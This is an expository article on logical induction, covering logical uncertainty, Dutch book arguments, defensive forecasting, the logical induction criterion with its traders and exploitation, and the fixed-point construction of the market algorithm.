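# Logical inductors: what has been proved, what is open, and what it takes to machine-check the theory

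## Uncertainty about mathematical facts

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit against it at limited risk. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the idea in *Logical Induction* (2016) and gave a computable example. They wanted a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has.

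Their example is a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. If the output depends on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw, thinking cannot settle it, and somebody has to look at the coin. If the program instead works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, anyone with enough time can calculate the answer, and a person's opinion about it can and should change through thought alone.

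People hold graded opinions of this kind all the time. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would say it has about a one in ten chance of being a 7, although the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly spread. Similarly, a mathematician who has not yet tried any divisors of a huge number N can reasonably give it a 1/ln N chance of being prime, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. New results can shift such opinions without settling the question. When Yitang Zhang published a bound on the gaps between primes in 2014, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

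Ordinary probability theory does not allow such opinions. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B holds in every case in which A holds. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, it is a truth of arithmetic that does not depend on the physical world, so 1+1=2 implies φ. Pr(φ) must then be at least Pr(1+1=2), which is 1. If φ is false, the same reasoning about its negation gives Pr(φ) = 0, so Pr(φ) can never be one tenth.

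Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for the requirement that a reasoner already be certain of every consequence of what it knows. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 1967) took up a complaint by the statistician Leonard Savage that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory of personal probability, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

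The usual defence of the law, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, treats a probability as a price. Someone who gives a sentence probability 0.51 will pay 51 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the sentence is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent gives 0.51 to both a sentence and its negation. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $1.02. Exactly one of them pays out, so the agent loses 2 cents whatever happens. (Had both prices been 49 cents, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets instead.) A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and the argument is that rational prices should not allow one.

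A bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing one logical fact that the agent doesn't, as the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990. Suppose the agent prices φ at 10 cents, and a bookmaker has computed the digit and found that it is not a 7. The bookmaker sells the agent the ticket and cannot lose. By this standard, every reasoner with unfinished calculations is irrational, which seems far too harsh. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting argument but count only bookmaker strategies that an efficient program can carry out. Making that precise takes some logic and some theory of computation.

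### Theories, proofs and prime sentences

A formal theory, written Γ, is a set of axioms in a language with a fixed grammar. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe addition, multiplication and induction on the whole numbers. A proof from Γ is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or the result of applying a stated rule to earlier lines. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a computer can go through all possible proofs one by one and eventually list every theorem. However, no computer can determine in general whether a given sentence will ever appear on the list.

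Some sentences are independent of Γ, meaning that Γ proves neither the sentence nor its negation. When Γ is Peano arithmetic, one example is the sentence expressing that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this sentence if it is in fact consistent, and it cannot refute the sentence if its theorems are true. By contrast, a long enough calculation settles what the 87,653rd digit of π is.

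Peano arithmetic is a first-order theory, which means that its sentences can contain "for every x" (∀x) and "there is an x" (∃x). Garrabrant and colleagues mostly want to ignore that structure and work with plain propositional logic, where the only connectives are "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". They do it by treating certain sentences as indivisible. These prime sentences are the atomic ones without free variables, such as 1+1=2, and the ones that open with a quantifier. Since ∀x is shorthand for ¬∃x¬, every first-order sentence is then a Boolean combination of primes. One of their examples is

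((1+1=2) ∧ (∀x: x>0)) → (∃y: ∀z: (7>1+1) → (y+z>2)).

Its three primes are "1+1=2", "∃x: ¬(x>0)" and the whole part that begins with ∃y. The sentence "7>1+1" is prime when it stands alone, but here it is within the part that begins with ∃y, so it does not count as a separate prime.

Because of this simplification, truth tables don't capture what the quantifiers mean. An assignment of true and false may mark both "0>0" and "∃x: ¬(x>0)" as false, even though 0 would then be just such an x. The two sentences are separate primes, so no rule of Boolean logic connects them. The connection has to come from an axiom, "if ¬(0>0), then ∃x: ¬(x>0)". In this treatment, a first-order theory therefore includes the axioms of first-order logic among its own, and the only rule of inference left is modus ponens (from A and "if A then B", infer B).

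### Computation and machine-checked proof

A function is computable if some program, given any input, stops after finitely many steps with the right output. The definition sets no limit on the number of steps. The function that returns the nth digit of π is computable, even though nobody will ever have the hardware to find the 10^100th digit by brute calculation. No computable function decides, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem of Peano arithmetic.

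A program is usually called efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps on input n never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. When n = 100, n² is ten thousand, while 2ⁿ is more than 10^30. The definition is loose, since it also allows n^50. In *Logical Induction*, n counts days, and a sequence of sentences is efficiently computable if a program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n.

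A mathematical sentence can be easy to write down but take a long time to decide. "The 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7" gets only slightly longer as n grows, but the known ways of finding the digit take at least about ten times as many steps each time n increases by one. A reasoner that understands the sentence but has not had time to compute the digit is logically uncertain about it.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, is software that checks formally written proofs. The user supplies definitions, a statement and a proof, usually on top of a library of earlier results, and a small core program accepts the proof only if every inference follows the rules. This check establishes only the statement as written, not that the definitions capture what their author had in mind. For example, a correct proof that no trader can profit would be useless if the formal definition of "trader" excluded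 all the interesting ones.

### Earlier proposals

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 proposed weaker consistency conditions for reasoners with limited time. Later work takes its notion of full consistency from Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964). An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent with respect to Γ if every theorem of Γ gets probability 1 and the disjunction of mutually exclusive sentences gets the sum of their probabilities. Gaifman showed that any coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of the complete, consistent extensions of Γ. Gaifman and Snir (1982) describe the same correspondence in terms of "worlds", matching each sentence with the set of worlds in which it is true.

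Coherence therefore allows doubt only about independent sentences, so it describes a reasoner who has already worked out every logical consequence. Hacking suggested requiring Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This removes the absurdity but doesn't address the central problem, which is what the probabilities should be before the proof is found.

The theory of predicting observations, as opposed to theorems, was much more complete and could serve as a model. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed feeding random bits to a universal computer, one that can imitate any other, and taking the probability of a data sequence to be the chance that the output begins with it. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple patterns get more weight. The resulting predictor does as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant amount of error. According to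 *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitányi, 2007), its main drawback is that it is not computable and can only be approximated.

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) considers numbering all sentences and applying Solomonoff's method to the sequence of their truth values. This fails because the method treats the truth values as plain data, so it keeps some probability on the negations of sentences that follow from what the reasoner has accepted. Demski's alternative builds a theory at random. The process draws sentences one at a time from a simple random grammar, discards any that contradicts those already kept, and continues forever. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. A theorem can never contradict the sentences already kept, so it is eventually added and has probability 1.

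A program can only approximate this process, because no program can always recognise that a set of sentences is consistent. It can draw many samples, search each for contradictions for a limited time, and raise the limit with every pass. Demski proved that the observed frequencies converge to the right probabilities.

Probabilities that converge to a coherent limit can still be unreasonable at every stage before a proof is found. Take a program that outputs a single number on input 7. An approximation could give probability 1 to both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" until the program has run, then correct itself, and its limit would still be coherent. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) raised this objection in *Inductive Coherence* and proposed a remedy. Suppose a fast program lists triples of sentences and, provably, exactly one sentence in each triple is true. They required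 that the probabilities given to the nth triple at stage n have a sum that approaches 1, even if the proofs grow far faster than the list. It follows that if a fast program lists only theorems, the probability given to the nth theorem at stage n approaches 1, even if its proof has not yet been found. The paper's conditions cover only provable relationships, not frequencies such as one in ten for the digits of π.

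Gaifman wanted a reasoner that sees more and more instances of "for every x, ψ(x)" to approach certainty in the general claim. Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that this condition cannot be combined with three other desirable properties: having a computable method of approximation, satisfying a weak form of coherence, and never assigning probability 0 or 1 without a proof. Logical inductors give up Gaifman's condition.

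### Defensive forecasting

Garrabrant and colleagues set prices so that a bettor whose strategy is known has nothing to gain. A similar method had appeared earlier in statistics. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a game with three players. In each round, Skeptic announces a betting rule S, which gives the size of the bet for every forecast p between 0 and 1. Forecaster then names a forecast p. Finally, Reality reveals the outcome y, which is 0 or 1, and Skeptic's capital changes by S(p)·(y − p).

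If S is continuous, Forecaster can always stop Skeptic's capital from growing. If S(p) is zero for some p, Forecaster chooses that p as the forecast, and there is no bet. Otherwise S has the same sign everywhere, because a continuous function that takes both signs must pass through zero. If S is positive everywhere, Skeptic always buys, so Forecaster chooses 1, and y − p cannot be positive. If S is negative everywhere, Skeptic always sells, so Forecaster chooses 0, and the sales cannot make money. This works however Reality behaves.

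This is useful because many desirable statistical properties can be expressed as betting rules. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Vovk and colleagues define a Skeptic who would get rich betting against a badly calibrated forecaster, then apply the theorem to obtain a forecaster that is well calibrated whatever the data.

Defensive forecasting relies on the bettor's stakes varying continuously with the price. The statistician Philip Dawid had constructed a Reality that sets the outcome to 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and to 0 otherwise, so no fixed forecasting method can be exactly calibrated against it. The defensive forecasts settle towards one half against this Reality, and a bettor with continuous stakes cannot exploit the miscalibration. A bettor who can switch abruptly from buying to selling at one half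 could exploit it.

Defensive forecasting is still in use, and *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys its algorithms. It is a forerunner of logical induction in method, but apparently not an acknowledged influence. Garrabrant and colleagues cite 2012 work by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock for the idea of treating beliefs as market prices, and their survey of related work omits defensive forecasting. The mathematical setting is also harder than the one Forecaster faces, which involves pricing one event per round and learning the outcome before the next. A reasoner about arithmetic has to price many logically connected sentences at once, some of which will never be proved or refuted.

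## The logical induction criterion

Some sentences will never be proved or refuted, so a reasoner cannot wait for every bet to be settled. Garrabrant and colleagues instead let bettors trade shares. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at its own prices every day. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to a given deductive process. These terms must be defined so that the criterion is demanding but a computer can still meet it.

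### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

Let S be the set of all sentences in the language. A pricing is a computable function

P: S → ℚ ∩ [0, 1],

which means that a program can take any sentence and return a fraction between 0 and 1. If P(φ) = 3/4, a share of φ costs 75 cents. A market is a computable sequence of pricings (P_1, P_2, P_3, …), one for each day, and P_n(φ) doubles as the probability that the reasoner gives φ on day n. The definition does not require the prices to be sensible. A market may price every sentence at 90 cents forever, contradictions included.

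Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. This separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count when the sum is much longer. Until the reasoner has counted and entered the result, its belief is the price in that day's column.

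A deductive process D is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences,

D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 ⊆ …,

where D_n holds what has been established by day n. One can think of a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The definition itself mentions neither proof nor truth, so any computable list that only grows will do.

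A world W assigns 1 (true) or 0 (false) to every sentence. It is propositionally consistent if it obeys the truth tables, so that W(φ ∧ ψ) = W(φ) ∧ W(ψ), W(¬φ) = ¬W(φ), and so on. The values of the prime sentences then determine the values of all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues write PC(D_n) for the set of plausible worlds on day n, which are the propositionally consistent worlds in which every sentence in D_n is true.

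A plausible world can be mathematically impossible. "The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is an 8" can both be true in a plausible world until D_n contains sentences that rule this out, because truth tables alone do not make the two incompatible. The set of plausible worlds shrinks as D_n grows. A deductive process is Γ-complete if the worlds that remain plausible on every day are exactly those consistent with the theory Γ. Listing only the axioms of Γ, one after another, is enough, because a world that obeys the truth tables and makes the axioms true also makes true whatever modus ponens derives from them.

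Unlike consistency with Peano arithmetic, plausibility is something a program can check, at least for any finite set of sentences.

### What a trader can do

A trader's order for one day might be 3φ − 2ψ, which means "buy three shares of φ and sell two shares of ψ". The quantities may depend on the prices, so in general they are formulas. Garrabrant and colleagues call these formulas expressible features, and build those for day n from a short list of ingredients:

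- the price P_i(φ) of any sentence φ on any day i up to and including n
- any rational number
- addition and multiplication
- the larger of two values, max(x, y)
- the "safe reciprocal", 1/max(1, x)

For example, max(0, P_6(φ) − P_7(ψ)) compares the price of φ on day 6 with the price of ψ on day 7. If the prices are 0.5 and 0.2, its value is 0.3, and if ψ has the higher price, its value is 0. The operations on the list can also be combined to give subtraction, absolute values and minimums, since min(x, y) = −max(−x, −y). They allow division by y when y is guaranteed to stay above some positive constant. Unlike an ordinary reciprocal, the safe reciprocal stays bounded near zero because its denominator never falls below 1.

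All of these operations are continuous, so a small change in prices produces only a small change in the order. "Buy one share if φ costs less than 50 cents" is not expressible, because the quantity jumps from 1 to 0 at 50 cents. A trader can come close with

max(0, min(1, 10·(0.5 − P_n(φ)))),

which buys a whole share at 40 cents or less, nothing at 50 cents or more, and a fraction in between. Replacing 10 with 1,000 narrows the band in between to a tenth of a cent.

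Garrabrant and colleagues describe the exact choice of operations as somewhat arbitrary. They needed formulas that are continuous, short enough for an efficient program to write down, and rich enough to pick out many kinds of mispricing. Their notation also lets a formula name an intermediate result and reuse it, so a trader can base today's order on its own earlier trades without repeating the same long expression.

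A trading strategy for day n combines the orders with a record of the cash:

T_n = c + ξ_1·φ_1 + … + ξ_k·φ_k, where c = −(ξ_1·P_n(φ_1) + … + ξ_k·P_n(φ_k)).

Each ξ_i is an expressible feature giving the number of shares of φ_i to buy, where a negative number means a sale. The cash term c is the amount the trader receives, or pays if c is negative. If a share of φ costs $0.40 and a share of ψ costs $0.30, the order 3φ − 2ψ costs 3 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = $0.60, and the full trade is −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ. Every trade is worth zero at that day's prices, because the cash term offsets the value of the shares.

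A trader is a sequence of such strategies, (T_1, T_2, T_3, …). It is efficiently computable if a program, given only the day number n, can write out T_n in time polynomial in n. The program can search for proofs or compute digits of π in that time, but it does not receive the market's prices, which are substituted later into the formulas it writes. The definition sets no starting budget or credit limit for traders, and they may sell shares they do not own.

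### Exploitation

After day n, a trader's holdings are the sum T_1 + … + T_n, which consists of cash and shares bought and sold. Their value in a world W is the cash plus $1 for each share of a sentence that is true in W. Many worlds are usually plausible, so the trader has a range of plausible net worths.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate a day's trading with an order that buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents each, sells three of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents each and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The order costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Before D has listed anything relevant, the best plausible world for the trader is one where 1+1=2 is true and Goldbach's conjecture is false, which puts the trader $1.53 ahead. In the worst, 1+1=2 is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true. The shares the trader bought are then worthless, it owes $4 on the shares it sold, and it is $6.47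 behind. Once D lists "1+1=2", the only plausible outcomes are a profit of $0.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false, so the trader is certain to profit even though the conjecture is unsettled.

A trader exploits the market P relative to D if the set

{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1, W ∈ PC(D_n) },

with the market's prices filled in, is bounded below but not above. The set collects the trader's plausible net worths over all days. Bounded below means that there is some sum, perhaps a very large one, that the trader's losses never exceed on any day in any world plausible on that day. Not bounded above means that no such limit exists for the gains.

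Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and D first lists the sentence on day 100. After day 99 the trader has paid $49.50 for 99 shares, and its plausible net worth runs from −$49.50 to +$49.50. From day 100 onwards every plausible world values each share at $1, so the trader's net worth on day n is n × 50 cents, which is $50 on day 100 and $500 on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its net worth grows without limit while its possible loss never exceeds $49.50. If D never settled the sentence, the same purchases would not exploit the market, because there would always be a plausible world in which the shares were worthless, and the loss in that world would grow by 50 cents a day.

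Traders can profit from sentences that are never proved, because a share is worth $1 in any plausible world where its sentence is true. Let φ and ψ be sentences that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, although it can prove "φ or ψ". A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. At first there may be a plausible world in which both sentences are false and the whole $5 is lost. Once D lists "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. A trader who could keep buying at those prices would exploit the market.

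Some mispricings need no proof at all. Every plausible world gives φ and ¬¬φ the same truth value, so a difference between their prices is free money. Garrabrant and colleagues give this strategy for day 5:

(P_5(¬¬φ) − P_5(φ))·(φ − P_5(φ)) + (P_5(φ) − P_5(¬¬φ))·(¬¬φ − P_5(¬¬φ)).

The term φ − P_5(φ) means "buy one share of φ at today's price". If φ costs 40 cents and ¬¬φ costs 55 cents, the strategy buys 0.15 shares of φ for 6 cents and sells 0.15 shares of ¬¬φ for 8.25 cents. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, which leaves a profit of 2.25 cents. If the prices are reversed, the signs change and the strategy again buys the cheaper sentence.

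In general, the strategy earns δ² dollars from a price gap of δ dollars. If the gap stayed at 15 cents, a trader repeating the strategy daily would exploit the market. If the gap on day n were 1/n dollars, the trader's total profit would be 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never reaches $1.65. That trader would not exploit the market, but another could multiply each day's order by n and earn 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The larger orders add no risk, because the shares still cancel. The gap therefore has to shrink faster than 1/n.

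### Why trades must be continuous

The ban on sudden jumps in a trader's orders matters because a sentence can refer to its own price. Let χ_n be the sentence "my price on day n is below 50 cents". Peano arithmetic can express it, since the market is a program and Gödel's methods allow a sentence to refer to itself. Running the program eventually shows whether χ_n is true.

Any price the market sets for χ_n is wrong. If the price is below 50 cents, χ_n is true, and a buyer gains the difference between the price and $1, which is 70 cents a share at a price of 30 cents. Otherwise χ_n is false, and a seller keeps the whole price. A trader that buys one share in the first case and sells one in the second therefore gains at least 50 cents on each bet. It can wait until D has settled one bet before making the next, so it never has more than $1 at stake. If the definition allowed this trader, the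 trader would exploit every computable market, and no computable logical inductor for Peano arithmetic could exist.

A continuous trader cannot switch so abruptly. Suppose it buys 10·(0.5 − p) shares at price p, selling when this number is negative. At 49 cents it buys a tenth of a share and makes about 5 cents. At 49.99 cents it buys a thousandth of a share and makes about a twentieth of a cent. At exactly 50 cents it doesn't trade, so the market can choose that price and lose nothing, even though χ_n is then false and 50 cents is far from its true value. More generally, a continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on precision, because the trader sees the prices but a small enough change in them makes almost no difference to its orders.

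The same argument protects Forecaster in the game of Vovk and colleagues. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) extends that game from yes-or-no events to more general outcomes and adds a restriction close to bounded risk. Skeptic starts with one unit of capital and must bet so that it can never fall below zero, and Forecaster wins if Skeptic's capital stays bounded. A trader in a logical market has more freedom, since its debt can have any finite limit. Its wealth is also harder to measure than Skeptic's capital, which is a single known number after each round, because many of the trader's shares may remain unsettled forever.

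### How the criterion weakens the ban on Dutch books

The classical condition forbids any set of bets that loses in every possible world, however the bookmaker found it. The reading notes *logical induction incomplete*, which cover the 2016 paper, point out that this gives the bookmaker the easier job, since one inconsistency is enough.

No program can meet the classical condition for arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel 2026) shows that a program can converge to probabilities that are coherent with respect to Peano arithmetic but cannot compute them. Suppose a program could compute each probability to within 1/4. It would return at least 3/4 for every theorem and at most 1/4 for every refutable sentence, so it would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do for Peano arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues also give little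 weight to convergence in the limit, because at any given stage nobody can tell how far the current value is from the final one.

A reasoner can lose some bets and still satisfy the logical induction criterion. If a trader has computed that the 87,653rd digit of π is not a 7, it can sell a share of "the digit is a 7" at 10 cents and keep the money, and the market can still be a logical inductor. But if the price stays at 10 cents after D has refuted the sentence, the trader can sell a share every day and make unlimited profit, which the criterion rules out. The criterion also allows opportunities for profit that only a very slow program could find or that depend on reacting to an exact price.

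The criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so it could price "1+1=2" at zero on day 1,000,000. But the criterion constrains more than the limit of each sentence's price, because a trader can bet on a new sentence every day. A market that kept making the same recognisable mistake about new sentences would eventually be exploited, even if it corrected each price once the proof arrived. The criterion therefore seems to avoid the complaint that Mercier and colleagues make about limits.

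The criterion is stricter than the classical condition in one respect. A Dutch book must profit in every possible world, whereas a trader exploits a market even if its gains are unlimited in only some of the worlds that remain plausible. Suppose a trader buys one share of a sentence at 50 cents, another when the price has fallen to 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total. If D never rules the sentence out, there is always a plausible world in which every share is worth $1, so the trader exploits the market even if the sentence is false and the shares will never pay anything.

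### What the criterion is relative to

"Logical inductor" is short for "logical inductor over D", where D is a deductive process. The same prices can meet the criterion for one deductive process and fail it for another. Garrabrant and colleagues call a market a logical inductor over a theory Γ if it meets the criterion for some Γ-complete process. They prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor, even if the process lists falsehoods.

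If the deductive process D is inconsistent, every market meets the criterion. If D lists both a sentence and its negation by some day, no plausible worlds remain from that day on. Each trader's set of plausible net worths then contains values from only finitely many days, so it is bounded above and no trader exploits the market. This is why the theorems about what logical inductors learn assume that Γ is consistent.

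The criterion also depends on which traders are allowed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues remark in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition". It is convenient because a polynomial-time program can call other polynomial-time programs as subroutines and still run in polynomial time. Limiting traders to about n² steps would give less capable inductors that could run faster, and a more generous limit would do the opposite.

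*Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows that a logical inductor for polynomial-time traders contains one for exponential-time traders. The contained inductor consists of the market's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth number is 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, with the deductive process taken on the same days. If an exponential-time trader could exploit this thinned-out market, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original by copying its trades on those days and doing nothing on the others. The copy has enough time because the nth of those days has such a large number that the running time allowed on it exceeds what the exponential-time trader needs at step n. Since no polynomial-time trader can exploit the original market, no exponential-time trader can exploit the thinned-out one. The converse fails, because good prices on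 those days do not prevent bad ones in between.

No computable market over Peano arithmetic can withstand every computable trader. A trader with unlimited computing time could run the market's program to find the day's price for χ_n before writing its order. The order would then be a constant, either "buy one share" or "sell one share", and would satisfy the continuity rule because constants are continuous. The trader would win at least 50 cents on every bet.

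## How a logical inductor is constructed

A trader that can run the market's program can beat the market, so a logical inductor must set its prices by a computation that no efficient trader can repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process D has a computable logical inductor by constructing such a computation, called LIA (short for "logical induction algorithm"). Each day LIA outputs a finite list of sentences with a fractional price for each. Every sentence not on the list has price 0.

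LIA has a large advantage because it receives the formulas for the traders' orders before it sets its prices. It can therefore try out prices, calculate how the trader would respond, and keep searching until it finds prices at which the trader gains almost nothing.

The algorithm has three subroutines. MarketMaker finds these prices for a single trader, Budgeter limits how much a trader can lose, and TradingFirm merges all the efficient traders into one trader, which is then given to MarketMaker.

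### Prices that one trader cannot beat

A trader might order 0.6 − p shares of a single sentence φ at price p. At 50 cents it would buy a tenth of a share, and at 70 cents it would sell a tenth. At 60 cents it does nothing, so the market sets the price at 60 cents. Another trader might buy one share whatever the price. The market then sets the price at $1, the most a share can ever pay out, so the trader cannot profit. If a trader always sells one share, the market sets the price at $0.

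Forecaster uses the same strategy in the game of Vovk and colleagues. When they ran it on a computer, they found the price with zero demand by repeatedly testing the midpoint of an interval and discarding the half that could not contain that price. Ten rounds locate the price to within about a thousandth.

Halving works because there is only one price to adjust. A trader who trades in several sentences can make each order depend on all the prices. Let V(φ) be the trial price of φ, and suppose a trader orders 0.3 + 0.5·V(ψ) − V(φ) shares of φ and 0.9 − V(φ) − V(ψ) shares of ψ. Changing either price changes both orders, and both orders are zero only when φ costs 50 cents and ψ costs 40 cents.

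To show that suitable prices always exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a map that adjusts prices in response to the trader's orders:

fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T[φ])).

Here T[φ] is the number of shares of φ that the trader orders at prices V. The map raises the price of anything the trader would buy, lowers the price of anything it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding a number of shares to a price makes little economic sense, but the map is only a device for the proof. If the trader orders 0.6 − p shares at price p, the map sends every price to 0.6, because p + (0.6 − p) = 0.6. If the trader always buys one share, the map sends every price to 1.

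A fixed point is a set of prices that the map leaves unchanged. At a fixed point the trader can be buying φ only if V(φ) = 1, since otherwise the map would raise the price. Similarly, it can be selling φ only if V(φ) = 0. In a world W, where W(φ) is 1 or 0, the day's trade is worth the sum of

T[φ]·(W(φ) − V(φ))

over all the sentences in the order. If the trader buys φ, the first factor is positive and the second is W(φ) − 1, which is never positive. If it sells φ, the first factor is negative and the second is W(φ), which is never negative. No term in the sum is above zero, so the trader cannot profit in any world. This covers every assignment of true and false, even one that makes a sentence and its negation both true.

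Fixed points exist by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map from a solid cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it is. In one dimension, this means that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must touch the diagonal. The cube here has one dimension for each sentence in the order, and its points are the possible combinations of prices.

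The map is continuous because the orders are, and Garrabrant and colleagues imposed the continuity rule on traders to make this step work. Without that rule, a trader could buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one share at 50 cents or above. The map would then send every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to $0, so it would have no fixed point.

Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, prove a similar result for forecasts with many or even infinitely many components. Their proof uses the Schauder–Tikhonov theorem, a version of Brouwer's theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces. They call their earlier result about a single yes-or-no event mathematically trivial, and this one less so.

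A trader's strategy can produce several fixed points. For example, a trader that orders p − 0.5 shares at price p, buying more as the price rises, has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. Any of these prices works, because the trader cannot profit at any of them.

### Finding the prices by search

Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding a fixed point, and the fixed point might be irrational. For example, if a trader orders 0.5 − p² shares at price p, the only fixed point is the square root of 0.5, which is irrational. The market's prices must be rational, so MarketMaker uses an approximation. On day n, it searches for rational prices at which the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars in any world.

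On day 10 the limit is 1/1024 of a dollar, or about 0.1 cents. At a price of 70 cents, this trader would buy 0.01 shares and could gain 0.3 cents, which is over the limit. At 70.7 cents it would buy about 0.00015 shares and could gain less than 0.005 cents, so 70.7 cents is acceptable.

In *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, Fletcher (2017) summarizes the tolerance as a limit on prices, so that the trader buys only above 1 − 2^−n and sells only below 2^−n. The 2016 paper instead limits the trader's total gain, so it allows the purchase at 70.7 cents, which Fletcher's version would rule out.

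MarketMaker finds its prices by brute force, testing every possible list of fractional prices in turn. There are infinitely many worlds, but the trader's gain depends only on the truth values of the sentences in its order, so an order with k sentences gives at most 2^k cases to check. Each case takes a finite calculation with fractions, because the operations in a trader's formula turn fractions into fractions.

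The search is also guaranteed to end. The trader's largest possible gain is the maximum of finitely many continuous functions of the prices, so it is continuous too. Since it is at most zero at the fixed point, it is below 2^−n at all prices close enough to that point. Some of those prices are rational, and the search eventually reaches one of them.

The construction uses Brouwer's theorem only to prove that the search for prices ends, although the search may take an extremely long time. A machine-checked version of this proof would therefore have to include the theorem, even though the program never calculates a fixed point.

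If MarketMaker sets the prices every day, the trader's total gain in any world is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. The trader therefore does not exploit the market, whatever the deductive process is.

Prices that one trader cannot exploit can still be absurd. Against a trader that buys a share of "1+1=3" every day, MarketMaker sets the price of "1+1=3" at $1. Vovk and colleagues found the same problem in their game. If Skeptic tests only whether events happen more often than Forecaster predicts, Forecaster can pass the test by announcing a probability of 1 in every round. The prices become reasonable only if the market has to withstand many different traders at once.

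### Why traders need budgets

The obvious way to face several traders is to add their orders together and treat the sum as one trader. Suppose trader A orders 0.6 − p shares and has weight 1/2, while trader B orders 0.3 − p shares and has weight 1/4. The combined order is

(1/2)·(0.6 − p) + (1/4)·(0.3 − p) = 0.375 − 0.75p,

which is zero at 50 cents. This is the average of 60 cents and 30 cents, with A counting twice as much as B. At 50 cents, A's part of the order is to buy 0.05 shares and B's part is to sell 0.05 shares, so the two cancel.

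However, the combined trader can break even while one of its members profits without limit. Suppose A and B place these orders on a new sentence every day, and D lists each sentence as a theorem the day after. Before weighting, A pays 5 cents for a tenth of a share that turns out to be worth 10 cents, so it gains 5 cents a day forever. B sells a fifth of a share and loses 10 cents a day. After weighting, A's gain and B's loss are both 2.5 cents, so the combined trader earns nothing even though A exploits the market.

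Budgeter prevents this by cutting off traders that lose too much. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars. In each plausible world, the money left is b plus the value of the trader's trades so far. Budgeter compares this with the amount that today's order would lose in the same world and multiplies the whole order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

1 / max(1, today's loss ÷ money left).

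Suppose the budget is $10 and the trader is down $7 in some plausible world, leaving $3. If today's order could lose $6 in that world, Budgeter halves the order. If the trader can afford today's loss in every plausible world, the factor is 1 and the order is unchanged.

Budgeter also places no more orders for the original trader after any day on which its net worth is −b or less in a world plausible that day. An order that Budgeter scales down is therefore the trader's last, since the full order would have taken its net worth below −b in such a world.

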